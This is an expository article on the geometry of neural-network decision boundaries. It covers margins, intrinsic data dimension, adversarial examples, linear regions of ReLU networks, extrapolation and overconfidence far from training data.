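# Decision boundaries in high-dimensional neural networks: linear behaviour, blind spots and overconfidence away from the data

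## Classifiers, decision boundaries and high-dimensional space

A neural network classifier is a function that, after training on labelled examples, assigns every possible input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top answer changes from one class to another. The training examples occupy only a thin part of the space of possible inputs, but the function covers the whole space, so the network also labels television static, blank frames, and photographs that someone has altered to cause a wrong answer. Networks often give confident answers to meaningless inputs, and a change too small to see can move a correctly classified photograph across the boundary. Researchers still disagree about why. Most explanations are geometrical and concern where the boundary lies, how flat it is and how close it is to the data.

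Most of the experiments use images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. If these numbers are treated as coordinates, the image is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of this size, 50,000 of them for training. Images in MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 dimensions. Those in ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, have 150,528 at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. No training set comes close to filling such a cube. The CIFAR-10 cube has 2³⁰⁷² corners, a number with 925 digits, so no training set could include even one example per corner.

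### Logits, confidence and the boundary

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, the logit. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. For n classes with logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

which is the form that Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, give in their review of the field. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and the network's confidence is that highest probability.

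If the logits for cat, dog and frog are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.67. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same result, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 20, 10 and 0 differ by more, and raise the confidence in "cat" above 0.9999. Confidence therefore measures how far the top logit is above the others, and the formula includes no measure of whether the input resembles the training data.

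Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the logits alone determine the decision boundary. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) defines the boundary as the set of points that have inputs with different top classes arbitrarily close to them. The boundary between cats and dogs, for example, is where those two logits tie for the highest value. A tie is a single equation, which removes one dimension, so in a 3,072-dimensional cube the boundary is a 3,071-dimensional surface. In networks with piecewise linear units, this surface consists of flat pieces. Two classes share the highest probability on the boundary, so confidence there cannot exceed one half.

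### Margin and the two norms

The margin of an input is its distance to the decision boundary, or equivalently the length of the smallest change that alters the network's answer. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) notes that the older literature on linear classifiers used the word for a property of the whole classifier, the smallest such distance over all the training points. For neural networks, it is more useful to define a margin for each input.

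Length is usually measured in one of two ways. The Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the coordinates. The max norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. The choice between them hardly matters in three dimensions, but it matters a great deal in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. If every coordinate of such an image changes by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the change has a max norm of 0.03 and a Euclidean norm of 1.74. Changing a single coordinate could not produce that Euclidean length, because no coordinate can move by more than 1.

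The usual test distances on CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in the Euclidean norm and 8/255 in the max norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses both. A Euclidean change of 0.5, spread evenly, shifts each coordinate by a little over two brightness levels.

No formula gives the margin of a realistic network, so researchers search for it by following the network's gradients and report the shortest label-changing step they find. A published margin is therefore an upper bound, and a better search may shrink it. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the best searches on three CIFAR-10 networks found median Euclidean distances with a geometric mean of 0.38, whereas the longest diagonal of the cube of possible images is 55.4. Two of the networks had special training to resist label-changing steps, so the ordinary one presumably had an even shorter margin.

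### The data manifold

Almost every point in the cube is meaningless as an image, so picking the 3,072 numbers at random produces coloured static. Natural images occupy a small, highly organised part of the space. A few kinds of change to a photograph, such as brightening it, shifting the frame or turning the object, produce another photograph, but nearly all others produce noise. The data manifold is the lower-dimensional set near which natural data lie. Its codimension is the number of input dimensions minus the dimension of the manifold. A sheet of paper in a room has two dimensions and a codimension of one. For images, the codimension is larger than the dimension.

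Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets. Their method measures how quickly the number of neighbours of an image grows with distance. Doubling the radius takes in four times as many neighbours on a surface and eight times as many in a solid, so the dimension can be calculated from the growth rate. They first tested the method on dog pictures from an image generator with only ten numbers free to vary, and the estimates settled around ten. On real collections, the estimates varied with the number of neighbours used, from 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. The codimension would then be about 3,050 for CIFAR-10 and more than 150,000 for ImageNet.

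These estimates of intrinsic dimension are rough. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight methods on MNIST's images of the digit 1. Seven gave estimates between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. On 698 pictures of a sculpted face, which differ only in camera position and lighting and should therefore have three dimensions, the same methods gave estimates from 3.5 to 26. The codimension of the MNIST images is still large even at the highest estimate, since 85 dimensions out of 784 leave roughly 700.

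The word "manifold" is also an idealisation. In mathematics, a manifold looks like ordinary flat space of one fixed dimension around every point. Three lines that meet in a Y are one-dimensional but fail this test at the junction. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) gives this example and argues that the data have been observed to be low-dimensional, for which "manifold" is a misnomer. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, 2022) found that a set of separate pieces with different dimensions fits common image collections better than a single connected sheet does. Real images also lie near such a set, not exactly on it, as *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) acknowledges before assuming exact membership in its proofs. Theorems about the data manifold therefore describe an idealised set, but most arguments about decision boundaries need only the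 fact that, at a typical image, a few dozen directions lead to other natural images and thousands lead away from them.

### Random changes and chosen changes

High dimension has another consequence that does not involve the data. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance r from it. The shortest step across is perpendicular to the boundary and has length r. Anyone who can compute the network's gradients can find that direction, at least approximately. What about a step in a random direction?

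Let w be the perpendicular direction and v the random one, both of length 1, and let d be the number of dimensions. A step of length t along v makes progress toward the boundary only through the component of v along w. The squares of the d components of v add up to 1, and no component has any advantage over the others, so each square averages 1/d. The component along w therefore has a typical size of 1/√d. To cover the distance r at that rate, the step must have a length of about

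t ≈ r × √d

For a CIFAR-10 image with r = 0.25, this is 0.25 × 55.4, or about 14. If the chosen change is spread evenly over the image, it moves each coordinate by roughly one brightness level out of 256. The random change moves a typical coordinate by a quarter of the range from black to white, which looks like heavy static.

The distance to the boundary varies between random lines. For a flat boundary, roughly a third of random lines reach it within r√d, and about half need more than 1.5 times that distance. These figures allow travel in both directions along the line. A step in a single random direction has an even chance of heading away from the boundary, in which case it will never reach it, however long the step is.

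Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version. They let the attacker choose the best step within a random subspace of m dimensions, so that m = 1 is pure noise and m = d is a free choice. With high probability, the shortest step that crosses the boundary is about √(d/m) times the margin, up to constants that are close to 1 for large m and loose for a single direction. When d = 3,072, letting the attacker choose within a random subspace of 31 dimensions, about 1% of the total, reduces the necessary step from about 55 margins to 10.

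The theorem also covers curved boundaries, but only if they bend very gently. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least about 15,000 margins. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure the curvature directly, so they tested the theorem's predicted step lengths on two small networks and two larger ImageNet networks, with subspaces ranging from the full space down to a hundredth of its dimensions. The average step was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length in every case. Two-dimensional slices of the boundary also looked nearly flat, except where three classes meet.

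The gap mostly does not depend on using the Euclidean norm. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extended the result to other kinds of noise, including noise that stays within a max-norm limit. The factor remains of order √d for a flat boundary with a typical orientation. They also give an exception. A classifier that uses only one pixel has no such gap in the max norm, because noise of a given max norm moves that pixel about as far as an attacker with the same limit could. The gap comes from the network adding up evidence from many coordinates.

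The margin can also be calculated from the error rate on noisy inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) does this for a flat boundary and Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to each coordinate. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary must lie 2.33 standard deviations from the original point, at a distance of 0.23. This distance is the same in any number of dimensions, but the typical length of the noise grows with √d. In three dimensions, a typical noisy point lies 0.17 from the original, closer than the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, it lies 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far as the nearest error.

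Ford and colleagues then compared real networks with this calculation. For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, searched for the nearest error, and plotted the noise level against the distance to that error. Most images fell near the line expected for a flat boundary. They concluded that, given how often the networks fail on noise, small adversarial changes can be explained without a strange boundary.

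This argument explains the ratio well, but it doesn't explain the margin r itself. The same geometry would hold for a classifier with a margin of 5, but a random step would then have to be 277 long, five times the diagonal of the cube. Neither noise within the pixel range nor a small chosen change would be likely to cause an error. Most of the dispute is about why trained networks end up with margins well below 1. The ratio does explain why the problem was easy to miss. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observe that in most random cross-sections of the input space, the boundary appears to be a comfortable distance from the data.

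### The discovery of adversarial examples

The experiments that exposed the problem date from 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from an assumption that most people in computer vision shared: if a network classifies an image correctly, it will also classify correctly everything in a small enough neighbourhood of that image. They set out to find the nearest counterexample. For an image x and a wrong class l, they posed the problem of finding the change r that would

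- minimise the Euclidean norm of r,
- subject to the network classifying x + r as l,
- with every coordinate of x + r staying between 0 and 1.

The exact problem is too hard to solve for a neural network, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used a penalty instead of requiring the network to assign label l to the changed image. It minimised c × |r| + loss(x + r, l), where x is the original image, r is the change, and the loss is low when the network favours l. A larger constant c penalises large changes more heavily. For a given c, the paper solved this with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that respects the pixel limits, and it searched over c for a solution that the network labelled l. The results are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them.

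The method worked on every image tested, in every network. One of these networks was AlexNet, which had made deep learning famous on ImageNet the year before. The paper shows a random selection of photographs beside their altered versions, and AlexNet classified every altered version as "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The differences were too faint to see until magnified tenfold. Across 64 such examples, the average distortion (the root-mean-square change per pixel value) was 0.0065, which is less than two brightness levels out of 256.

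On MNIST, they compared the effects of adversarial distortion and Gaussian noise on several small networks. The third column below gives the average distortion that reduced each network's accuracy on its training images to zero. The last two columns give the error rate on those images under noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 per pixel.

| Network (Szegedy and colleagues) | Test error | Adversarial distortion for 100% error | Error, noise 0.1 | Error, noise 0.3 |
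|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, medium weight penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, very strong weight penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

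Deliberately chosen distortions of 0.058 made the network with two layers of 100 units misclassify every image, while random noise five times as large caused errors on only one image in twenty. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable for a person, left accuracy at 51%. The linear classifiers in the table have no hidden layers, yet the first of them failed at about the same distortion as the deeper networks.

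To test whether a network's flaws are specific to its training run, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. The smallest changes that fooled a network from the first half gave a network of the same design from the second an error rate of only 5.9%, compared with 2.1% on unaltered test images and 2.4% under random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes to a distortion of 0.1, in the same directions, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. The two networks had no training images in common, but their boundaries were close to the data in partly the same directions.

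The effect was weaker, but still present, when the networks differed in design. Enlarged changes made for a first-half network with layers of 123 and 456 units caused 22% errors on the second-half network. Those made for the second-half network caused 27% and 50% errors on the two first-half networks. So the flaws are not purely accidents of one training run, although much of each change is specific to the network it was built for.

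Szegedy and colleagues had no settled explanation for adversarial examples, but suggested that they lie in rare "pockets" scattered densely through the input space. A rival linear explanation soon followed, along with a one-step attack based on it, the fast gradient sign method. The networks in these experiments are long obsolete, but Scionis and colleagues still described deep networks as vulnerable in July 2026. They evaluate defences by solving nearly the same minimisation, usually without fixing the wrong class in advance.

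## Piecewise linear networks and how they extrapolate

The linear explanation starts from the fact that most image classifiers of the past decade consist of linear operations with a very mild nonlinearity between them, so they compute functions made of flat pieces. Such a function can look curved near the training data, but far enough away it runs straight, whatever the true relationship is there. How far away this happens, and whether it matters for photographs, is less settled.

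### The affine form of a ReLU network

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases), and passes every resulting number through an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone: ReLU(t) = max(0, t). With one hidden layer, the network computes

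f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

For a particular input x, some hidden units receive a positive number and are "on", and the rest are "off". Let S be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. At this input, applying ReLU has the same effect as multiplying by S, so

f(x) = W₂S(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = Vx + a

with V = W₂SW₁ and a = W₂Sb₁ + b₂. Deeper networks take the same form, with one on–off matrix per hidden layer. For two hidden layers, V = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give the derivation for any depth. As long as no unit switches on or off, V and a stay constant. A linear region is a part of input space in which this holds, so that the network computes a single affine function there (a linear one plus a constant).

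A network with one input and six hidden units makes this concrete:

h(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) + 2 ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 ReLU(−x − 2)

The weights are chosen by hand so that h(x) equals x² at every whole number from −3 to 3. Between 1 and 2, only the units ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) are on, and the network computes x + 2(x − 1) = 3x − 2. In this region V is 3 and a is −2. At x = 2 another unit switches on, and the slope rises to 5.

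With many inputs, the condition that keeps a unit on or off is a linear inequality, which divides the input space in two. A region in a network with N hidden units is therefore the intersection of N half-spaces, a convex shape with flat sides. The difference between two logits is also affine inside a region, so the decision boundary consists of flat pieces.

The derivation also applies to networks with more kinds of layers than the plain ones above. Hein and colleagues point out that convolutions, average pooling and skip connections are linear, and that max pooling and leaky ReLU are piecewise linear. The derivation does not apply to transformers, because their attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another and their activation functions are usually smooth.

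Near-linear units are popular because they are easy to train. Training follows the gradient of the loss, and the gradient for an early layer includes a factor from the activation function of every later layer. The older sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, has a slope of at most 1/4, so ten sigmoid layers can shrink a gradient by a factor of about a million unless large weights compensate. A ReLU that is on has a slope of exactly 1, so it does not shrink the gradient. If the linear explanation is right, the near-linearity that makes these networks easy to train is also part of what makes them vulnerable.

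### Three claims about linearity

"Almost linear" needs a definition, because every smooth function looks linear from close enough. Let g be the gradient of a logit f at the input x. The logit is almost linear along a step δ if

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ g · δ

with an error that is small compared with the change itself. In words, the slope at the start of the step is enough to predict the value at the end. Three different claims about networks use the same vocabulary, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

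- **Exactly linear within a region.** This is true of every piecewise linear network, by the derivation above, but a region may be tiny.
- **Roughly linear over a longer path.** This depends on how much the slopes of successive regions differ, so it needs measurement.
- **Linear far from the data.** This concerns the outermost regions, which extend to infinity.

The six-unit network is exactly linear within each region but not along longer paths, since its slope changes from −5 to 5 across the data. A network with a thousand regions would be almost linear everywhere if all its slopes lay between 0.99 and 1.01. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) makes the same point in terms of second derivatives, which are zero inside the regions, so the function bends only at the borders.

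An attack on a classifier needs the network to be roughly linear over the whole step from the original image to the altered one. Exact linearity inside a region is little evidence of this, because the borders between regions are very close together. Researchers have tested for rough linearity directly along attack directions.

### How many regions trained networks use

A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ on–off patterns, and special designs come close to exponential growth. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a known construction that produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 units, so 34 units are enough for 1,024 teeth. The construction is fragile, and most of the teeth disappeared when Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases.

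Ordinary networks have far fewer linear regions than the maximum possible. Hanin and Rolnick proved that with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units. They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST and counted the regions exactly along lines through the origin and a training image. The count was close to the number of units at the start, fell slightly early in training, and then recovered. A network with three hidden layers of 64 units would have about 192 regions along such a line, compared with 2¹⁹² conceivable activation patterns.

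*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), by the same two researchers, extended the count to planes. A two-dimensional slice through MNIST space contained about N²/2 regions for a network with N units, or about 1,800 for 60 units, and the number barely changed over 20 passes through the training data. Strictly, they counted areas with a single on–off pattern. The network can compute the same affine function on two neighbouring areas, which then form one linear region, but this is rare in practice.

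"Few" applies to lines and planes, not to the whole input space. If the network has fewer units than the input has dimensions, as with 192 units and 784 pixels, the paper's general upper bound is again 2ᴺ, so it adds no restriction.

The regions are also narrow. Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest region border and found that it stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of units. For 192 units, that is 0.002 to 0.008. The distortion of 0.058 per pixel that made one of Szegedy and colleagues' small MNIST networks misclassify images has a Euclidean length of about 1.6, which is hundreds of times as far. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but it shows that a step that changes the label can leave the region it starts in.

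These experiments stopped after 20 passes through the data, and much longer training changes the result. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) placed a small 25-dimensional probe around each data point and counted the units that switched somewhere within it. In their networks, the count typically fell at first, rose until the network fitted its training data, and then fell again. For a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the second fall began after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes through the data.

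Humayun and colleagues computed exact two-dimensional slices through three training images to locate the borders. The borders had moved away from the images and gathered along the decision boundary, leaving large flat regions around the data. Accuracy under attack began to rise at about the same time. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, it eventually came close to accuracy on unaltered images. But the attack on most of these networks took only ten gradient steps, so the reported accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy under a stronger attack.

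This migration depends on the training method. Adding batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network during training, delayed or removed the late gain in robustness. When networks were trained with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet collection, the density of borders around the data kept rising throughout training. Humayun and colleagues have no theory of why the borders first gather around the data and later leave.

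Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, saw a similar late drop in their experiments and formally defined border density. They define it as the expected area of region borders per unit of volume under small random shifts in the biases, averaged over the data. Under their assumptions, this density limits how much the network's output varies on average over the data. A limit on the average gives weak protection against an attacker who looks for the worst direction at a particular image, so the link to robustness remains suggestive. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (September 2026) treats the redistribution of borders during training as established and measures it class by class.

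### Following a ray outward

Training can move the borders between linear regions near the data, but geometry determines what happens far away. Multiplying any input x by a growing number β moves βx outward from the origin along a ray. A lemma in Hein and colleagues' paper states that beyond some value of β, the ray stays in one linear region.

A piecewise linear network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, so a ray βx from the origin crosses each region in at most one unbroken stretch. Since finitely many stretches cover an infinite ray, at least one must be infinite. From the start of that stretch, the network's output is βVx + a with fixed V and a, so every logit changes at a constant rate as β grows. Hein and colleagues use this to prove a theorem about confidence far from the data.

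The six-unit network illustrates the lemma's effect on prediction. Its last unit on the right switches on at x = 2, so the network computes 5x − 6 for every larger x. Within the fitted range from −3 to 3, its error is at most 0.25. Beyond 3, the error is x² − (5x − 6) = (x − 2)(x − 3), which grows without limit.

| x | x² | Network output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
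| 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 | 56 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 494 | 9,506 |

More units and more data would hardly help. The curve x² has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so even a perfect fit up to that point could at best continue along the tangent, 6x − 9. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) uses this line as its idealised case. The line's error is (x − 3)², which is 9,409 at x = 100, compared with 9,506 for the six-unit network.

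Rocha and colleagues also trained networks on the same task. With twelve ReLU units, increasing the training sample from 5 points to 150 cut the error inside the training range from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the network placed its bends better. Outside that range, how the networks failed depended on the activation function. Sigmoid networks level off because each unit does, and theirs flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of 64 GELU units, the smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. It continued in a straight line on each side, with slopes of −5.93 and 5.50, even though its activation function is smooth.

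Linear extrapolation is harmless where the true function is also linear. For example, a ReLU network can learn |x| from a range that includes the corner at zero and then extrapolate almost without error. Rocha and colleagues add that the training range must contain every bend in the function. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth could represent the other forty-seven, but its training data don't show where they are.

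### When outputs continue in a straight line and when they drift to a constant

The ray lemma doesn't specify how far from the data a network reaches its last linear region, so in principle the network could bend many more times before then. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that trained ReLU networks usually become nearly linear soon after leaving the training range. They trained networks on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions just outside that range. The coefficient of determination, which is 1 for a perfectly straight line, was above 0.99 in every case.

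Xu and colleagues also proved that, along any fixed direction, the network's slope at distance t from the origin differs from its final value by order 1/t. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer in an idealised regime with infinitely many units, a particular random initialisation and infinitely small training steps. Regions barely move during training in that regime, as Patel and Montúfar note, so the theorem does not capture how region borders move late in training. Xu and colleagues' experiments with finite networks of several depths and widths are better evidence that the behaviour is general.

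As the theorem implies, their networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They learned a linear function and extrapolated it correctly when the training data spread in all directions from the origin, but the error outside the data was much larger when some coordinates were always positive in training, or when one never varied. Xu and colleagues connect this to misleading correlations. If camels appear only in deserts in the training data, for example, some combinations of features are missing, and the data don't determine how the network behaves on them.

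Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report what looks like the opposite. As inputs became less like the training data, outputs tended to drift toward a constant, which was close to the output that would have the lowest average loss on the training set if the network gave it for every input. For a classifier, that output is the list of class frequencies, so on CIFAR-10 it gives every class a probability of 0.1.

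Kang and colleagues tested image and text models on eight datasets, with shifts such as noise, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by unfamiliar users. They measured the shift by training a simple classifier to tell the shifted data from the training data. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the average output was to the constant.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the inner layers. The weight matrices of a trained network respond mainly to the few directions in which the training data vary. Unfamiliar inputs produce inner values that lie partly outside these directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal, and by the last layers the biases dominate. When they set the inner values at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases contributed, the output was close to the best constant.

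The constant depends on the training loss, so a designer can choose it. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is −3.5, so the best constant prediction gives declining the highest reward. The networks declined more often as the images became noisier.

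This pattern has exceptions. On an MNIST classifier, adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method produced larger activations than ordinary digits and outputs farther from the constant. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack aligns the activations more closely with the weights. A network that estimated age from faces followed the pattern for blurred photographs but not for speckled ones. It predicted higher ages as the speckle increased, perhaps because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles.

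Rocha and colleagues explain the two findings by assigning them to different kinds of network. They expect outputs to diverge in networks that predict unbounded quantities without normalisation layers, and to drift toward a constant in networks where inputs are high-dimensional and softmax or normalisation keeps the outputs bounded. This explanation is incomplete, because Kang and colleagues saw the inner values shrink in networks without normalisation too. And although softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, a classifier can still put nearly all its probability on one class.

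The kind of change to the input matters more. Xu and colleagues follow an input outward to ever larger values, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly replace it with an unfamiliar input of ordinary size. Both effects can occur in the same ReLU network without biases. Noise of ordinary size may activate its units only weakly and give logits near zero, but doubling every pixel exactly doubles every logit, so the logits still grow linearly as the noise is scaled up.

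For quantities with no natural limit, such as distances or prices, a ReLU network can be expected to continue linearly. Image pixels have a fixed range, so the ray may exit the cube of possible images long before it reaches its last linear region. For unfamiliar images, the drift toward a constant better describes the network's average response, though individual images may still receive confident answers.

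### What finite data leave open

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that training data alone cannot determine how a network should continue outside the training range. For any bounded range, infinitely many functions agree within it to any chosen tolerance but differ by any amount outside it, so a network that fits one of them well within the range fits them all.

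Their main example is the sine function on the range from −π to π. Its degree-nine Taylor polynomial stays within 0.007 of the sine on that range, but at 3π, where the sine is 0, the polynomial is about 796.

For noisy data, Aguilar and colleagues make the argument precise. Suppose two candidate functions differ by ε on average (as a root mean square) over the training range, and the data are n measurements with noise of standard deviation σ. Any method of choosing between the candidates then has a success rate, for at least one of them, of no more than

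Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sine and the polynomial differ by about 0.0015 in this sense, much less than their largest gap. With 100 measurements and noise of 0.1, the limit is then about 53%, where coin-flipping gives 50%. Cross-validation and other checks on held-out data from the same range face the same limit. Ten thousand measurements raise it only to about 77%. A million would separate these two functions almost perfectly, but other pairs lie closer together, and more data from inside the range never eliminates all of them. A narrow strip of data from just beyond the edge can help much more, because that is where the candidates start to separate.

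In the experiment, a network with five hidden layers of 256 units learned the sine function from noiseless data between −π and π. Its average error was 0.3% within that range and 155.9% between π and 3π. The units used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, so this failure is not specific to ReLU. An otherwise identical network that received sin x and cos x instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. These inputs repeat every 2π, so the range from π to 3π contained only input values already covered in training.

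The designers of the second network built in the fact that the sine is periodic and supplied the sine itself as one of the inputs, so the network did not discover the periodicity from the data. If the true function had been the polynomial, the same predictions would have been wrong by 99.8%. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, had a similar limitation. It continued the sine with an error of only 8.9%, but it also continued data from the polynomial as a sine wave.

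The argument shows that something other than the data must determine how a network extrapolates, but not which extrapolation a given network will produce. In ReLU networks, the architecture and training procedure determine this, and they tend to produce straight lines or a constant, with no particular reason to expect either to be correct.

### Is all prediction in high dimensions extrapolation?

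All this assumes a clear difference between predicting within the training data and beyond it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) challenged that assumption using a standard definition of interpolation. Under this definition, a new input counts as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training set, meaning it is a weighted average of training inputs. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the training set must contain about 2^(d/2)/d examples, or about eleven trillion in 100 dimensions, before new points are likely to fall inside the hull.

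Data on a low-dimensional manifold can still be hard to interpolate, because a curved manifold can wind through many dimensions. In simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, even a one-dimensional curve needed exponentially many samples. Using the inner layers of a trained network did not help either. When they used 10 of the 512 values that an ImageNet network computes for each picture, 92% of CIFAR-10 test images fell inside the convex hull of the training set, but with 30 values none did. They concluded that working classifiers extrapolate almost all the time, and that the hull is therefore a poor guide to whether a prediction will be right.

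Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the choice of space matters. After compressing the last hidden layer into the few dimensions its activity uses, he found most test images inside the hull, though he agreed that the hull is not the relevant criterion. *Over-parameterization* (2022) argues that test images fall outside the hull in pixel space, but only to a limited extent.

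The disagreement is mostly about what "extrapolation" means. An ordinary test photograph lies outside the convex hull of the training data, yet networks usually label it correctly. Averaging training images of a cat and a lorry pixel by pixel gives an image that is inside the hull but resembles nothing in the training set. To understand how a decision boundary behaves near an input, it is more useful to ask whether the training data cover that neighbourhood than whether the input lies inside the hull.

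## Why networks are overconfident far from their training data

Far from the training data, a network's output continues in a straight line. This makes the error grow when the network predicts a distance or a price, and pushes confidence toward 100% when it classifies. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence rises this way in almost every direction, under a condition that trained networks nearly always meet. Their theorem concerns inputs of unlimited size, but pixels have a limited range, so it does not explain why networks are also overconfident on noise within that range. A remedy for one of these problems often does little for the other.

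### The theorem and its proof

As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the ray lemma implies that αx eventually stays in one linear region, where the logits are αVx + a. Row k of the matrix V, written vₖ, holds the slopes of the logit for class k. According to the theorem, if V has no two identical rows in any linear region, then for almost every x the confidence at αx tends to 1 as α grows.

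Along the ray, the logit of class k grows at the rate vₖ · x. Two classes with different rows can grow at the same rate only if (vₖ − vₗ) · x = 0. The inputs that satisfy this equation form a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the input space, and the word "almost" in the theorem excludes them. For every other x, a single class k has the highest rate. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(zₖ) gives its probability as

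pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(vₖ − vₗ) · x + aₗ − aₖ))

where the sum runs over all the other classes l. Every product (vₖ − vₗ) · x is positive, so every exponential shrinks toward zero and pₖ tends to 1. The constants aₗ − aₖ can only delay this.

Suppose a network has two classes, and the difference between their logits starts at zero and rises by 0.5 per unit of distance. The confidence at distance t is then 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5t)), which is 73% at distance 2, 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20. The calculation doesn't use the training data. The winning class depends only on the direction, and for most inputs that far out, neither class is correct.

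The condition on V fails in any outer region where every unit in the last hidden layer is off. V contains only zeros there, and the confidence stays fixed at the value set by the constants. Hein and colleagues think this is very unlikely to happen in all the outer regions of a normally trained network, and they know of no way to enforce it during training.

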